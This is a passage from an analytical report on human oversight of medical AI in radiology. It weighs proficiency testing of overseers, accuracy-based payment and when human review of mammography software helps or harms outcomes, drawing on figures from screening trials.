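CMS could require such tests of laboratories that use AI, since it already enforces rescreening and annual proficiency tests in cytology. It could also make the tests a condition for hospitals to take part in Medicare. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, which may give regulators a basis for similar tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and adds that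 overruling the system should not harm the careers of people with output targets.

### Paying for accuracy instead of volume

The case for paying for accuracy assumes that over-reliance is partly a choice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. A larger reward should therefore lead to more checking. However, the participants in those studies were solving mazes. In the best test on clinicians, Agarwal and colleagues offered a possible $120 bonus, which made no significant difference to radiologists who were already taking their time.

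A reward for catching errors would influence a doctor who hurries only if it covered the value of the time saved. Under the first section's assumptions, an extra minute costs the radiologist $3.26 and raises the chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points. The reward would have to be about $1,090 per error caught if the software errs on 1% of scans, and about $10,900 if it errs on 0.1%.

Both amounts are below the $20,000 of harm that the first section assumed for an average miss, but the payer would also have to reward errors that the radiologist would have caught anyway. If the extra minute raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, the payer would spend about $2,900 per additional error caught at the higher error rate and $29,000 at the lower one. The reward would therefore be worthwhile for mediocre software but not for very good software, unless the payer lowered the ordinary fee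 to compensate.

Almost any simple measure of accuracy is easy to game. About five women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, so a radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be right 99.5% of the time. Paying for each cancer found encourages needless recalls, and paying for each AI error caught encourages doctors to dispute correct outputs. Doctors might also avoid difficult patients. A fairer measure would be the number of correct overrides of the AI minus the number of incorrect ones on inserted cases, but with only 50 cases a year, much of an individual's bonus would depend on luck. Paying a whole department for its combined results would reduce this problem, but each doctor would gain less from their own accuracy.

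Medicare already adjusts many doctors' fees by up to 9% based on their scores for quality, cost and other measures, so CMS could add a measure of how well they catch AI errors. Private insurers could include a similar measure in their contracts with hospitals. An employer's daily quota could still influence doctors more than these payments do.

### When human review makes a better system worse

All four devices assume that a more attentive reviewer improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, give reason to doubt this. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

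For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of error are equally harmful, review improves on the AI alone only if

(share of wrong outputs overruled) ÷ (share of right outputs overruled) > (share of outputs that are right) ÷ (share that are wrong)

If the software is right 95% of the time, reviewers improve the results only if they are more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. Reviewers who overrule 30% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones meet this requirement, with a ratio of 30. If the software improves to 99%, the required ratio rises to 99, and the same reviewers make the results worse. The required ratio is lower when the errors reviewers catch are more harmful than the ones they introduce. If a missed disease does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, reviewers of negative results from the 99% software need a ratio of only about 5.

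PRAIM reports that radiologists in its AI-supported group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and that 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with seven in the group as a whole. Leaving aside the time spent, these recalls did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as a needless recall. If both readers spent 39 seconds on each examination tagged normal, which was the average in the AI viewer, they spent about 168 hours reading for each of the 20 cancers found.

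Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of roughly unchanged. This suggests that radiologists could make better use of much of the time they spend reading those examinations. However, the calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the readers missed, which may appear only after years of follow-up.

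Human judgment was more valuable for suspicious examinations. In MASAI, the software put 7.2% of women in its high-risk category, but the programme recalled only 2.1% of all women in the AI group. Recalling everyone in the high-risk category would have produced thousands more false alarms. A stricter threshold would avoid many of them but could miss cancers that radiologists found among the high-risk examinations.

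The accuracy figures in the veterinary experiment can mislead, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its answers at once and 90% for those who judged first. The AI raised fewer false alarms than either group but missed slightly more of the findings that were there.

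*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the software cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the images differed from the earlier ones. Software that is more accurate than its reviewers can therefore still need human checks, because its accuracy may change when a hospital installs it or replaces a scanner. Regularly checking a random sample, as Utah plans to do for prescription renewals, could reveal such a change without a person approving every result.
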